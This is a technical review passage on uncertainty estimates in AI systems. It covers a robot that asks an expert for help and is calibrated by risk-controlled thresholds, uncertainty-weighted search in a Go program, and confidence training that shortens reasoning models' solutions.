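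*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, a system in which a robot can get help from an expert during a task. The robot's model looks up expert demonstrations similar to the current scene, and a head estimates how far the model's next action will be from the one an expert would take. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise, the expert chooses the action.

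The researchers froze the robot model before training the head, so that the errors the head had to predict stayed fixed.

The researchers chose the threshold for asking for help by its effect on whole tasks, because an action error of a given size may ruin one task and not matter in another. They ran the robot on test tasks with each candidate threshold and kept only those with fewer failures than would be likely at the highest acceptable failure rate. Suppose that rate is 20% and the robot completes all 20 test tasks. If the true failure rate were 20%, the probability of this result would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so the threshold looks safe. With one failure, the probability of a result at least that good is 6.9%, which is weaker evidence. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance, so each has to meet a stricter standard. Of the thresholds that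 pass, the robot uses the one that makes it ask for help least often.

The table shows average results for one of the three robot models, over four sets of simulated tasks.

| When the robot asks for help | Tasks completed | Actions chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the demonstrations look unlike the scene | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the entropy of its actions is high | 70.2% | 59.1% |
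| When the head's estimate is high | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Any robot should do better when an expert chooses half its actions, so asking at random is a useful control. Random asking accounts for 2.7 points of the 9.2-point gain, and the other 6.5 come from asking at the right moments. Across the three models and four task sets, the robots met the target success rate in 11 of 12 cases.

Still, a gain of nine points is small when the expert chooses half of all actions. The other two models used the expert less often (21% and 33% of the time) and gained about 11 points each. The expert in these experiments was another trained model. If such a model is available, it may be simpler to use it for the whole task.

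### Weighing positions in a search

A program that plays a board game can use its uncertainty without involving anyone else, because it looks at many positions before choosing a move. KataGo's *Releases*, the release notes for an open-source Go program, list two outputs that estimate the network's own uncertainty about a position. Their names suggest that one concerns the chance of winning and the other the final score. The network learns by playing against itself, which makes it a rare example of a strong system that did not start from someone else's finished model.

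A search can use such estimates by giving less weight to positions that the network finds hard to judge. Suppose it looks at three positions and estimates the chances of winning as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, with predicted errors of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. The plain average is 0.43. Weighting each estimate by one divided by its predicted error gives

$$\frac{20 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.1}{20 + 20 + 4} \approx 0.55$$

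The move now looks slightly favourable. But if the third estimate was correct, the search has given too little weight to the opponent's best reply. Examining that position further would be safer, and a game program can do this by playing out more moves. A language model answering a factual question usually has no comparable way to investigate further when it is uncertain.

### Training a model on its own confidence

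Confidence training can also change how a model behaves even if the model has no separate uncertainty head. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models to predict their confidence partway through a solution. The models then wrote shorter solutions, although the training did not reward brevity.

The researchers interrupted each solution at several points, usually just before the word "Wait", and made the model give its best answer so far. The confidence label was the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities. For example, if the answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the label would be

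$$(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1.0)^{1/3} \approx 0.90$$

The model learned to write this number as a percentage. The loss covered only the percentage, not the reasoning before it, and the labels required no answer key.

After this training, the models solved problems normally, without stating any confidence. Across five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, the average number of tokens fell by 10% to 19%, depending on the model. Average accuracy changed by about one point at most, and not in a consistent direction.

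A control with shuffled labels suggests that the labels' content matters. With unshuffled labels, Gemma wrote 11.7% fewer tokens and Nemotron 9.7% fewer. When Hosseini and colleagues gave each stopping point a label from a different one, the length of Gemma's output barely changed and Nemotron's grew by 4.0%. Training on whether the interim answer was correct also worked less well. It lengthened Gemma's solutions by 5.9% and shortened Nemotron's by 2.9%.

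Unlike adding a head to a frozen network, this training changed the model itself. The models may have learned to detect when they were done, or the training may have made them more decisive in some other way. The study didn't intervene on their confidence to see whether they would stop earlier.

Using confidence as an explicit stopping rule was much riskier. One such method halved Nemotron's token use but lowered its average accuracy from 64.1% to 48.7%. The rule relied on output probabilities, so a head that scores partial answers or single steps might do better. Asking the model to state its confidence as it works is less promising, because stated confidence rarely dropped at the first error in Theron's study.

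Hosseini and colleagues trained the models to predict their own confidence, not to maximise it. This matters because optimising a model against its own uncertainty head can make the head less trustworthy.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

In all the systems with a gate or an alarm, any better answer comes from something other than the head. A reviewer corrects Gemma's doubtful answers, and an expert moves R2-VLA's robot arm. MICE leaves the task undone. SAFE's alarm may go off when a robot misses its grip and carries on as if it were holding the object, but the alarm gives no information about how to pick the object up.

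Trying again helps only if the model is sometimes right. If it answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the probability that five independent attempts include at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The head then has to identify a correct answer. If the model has learned the wrong fact and repeats it every time, even a perfect head could only reject all five attempts. Even when some attempts are correct, the benefit can be small. The step-level heads of Ni and colleagues were hardly better than the model's own probabilities at choosing among five or ten solutions.

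A high uncertainty score is more useful when it leads to new information. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used the head to choose when an expert's correction was worth collecting, then added the corrections to the demonstrations that the robot could look up. Over several rounds, the robot completed more tasks and asked for help less often. Each addition changed how the robot behaved, so the researchers had to run new test tasks and reset the threshold after every round.
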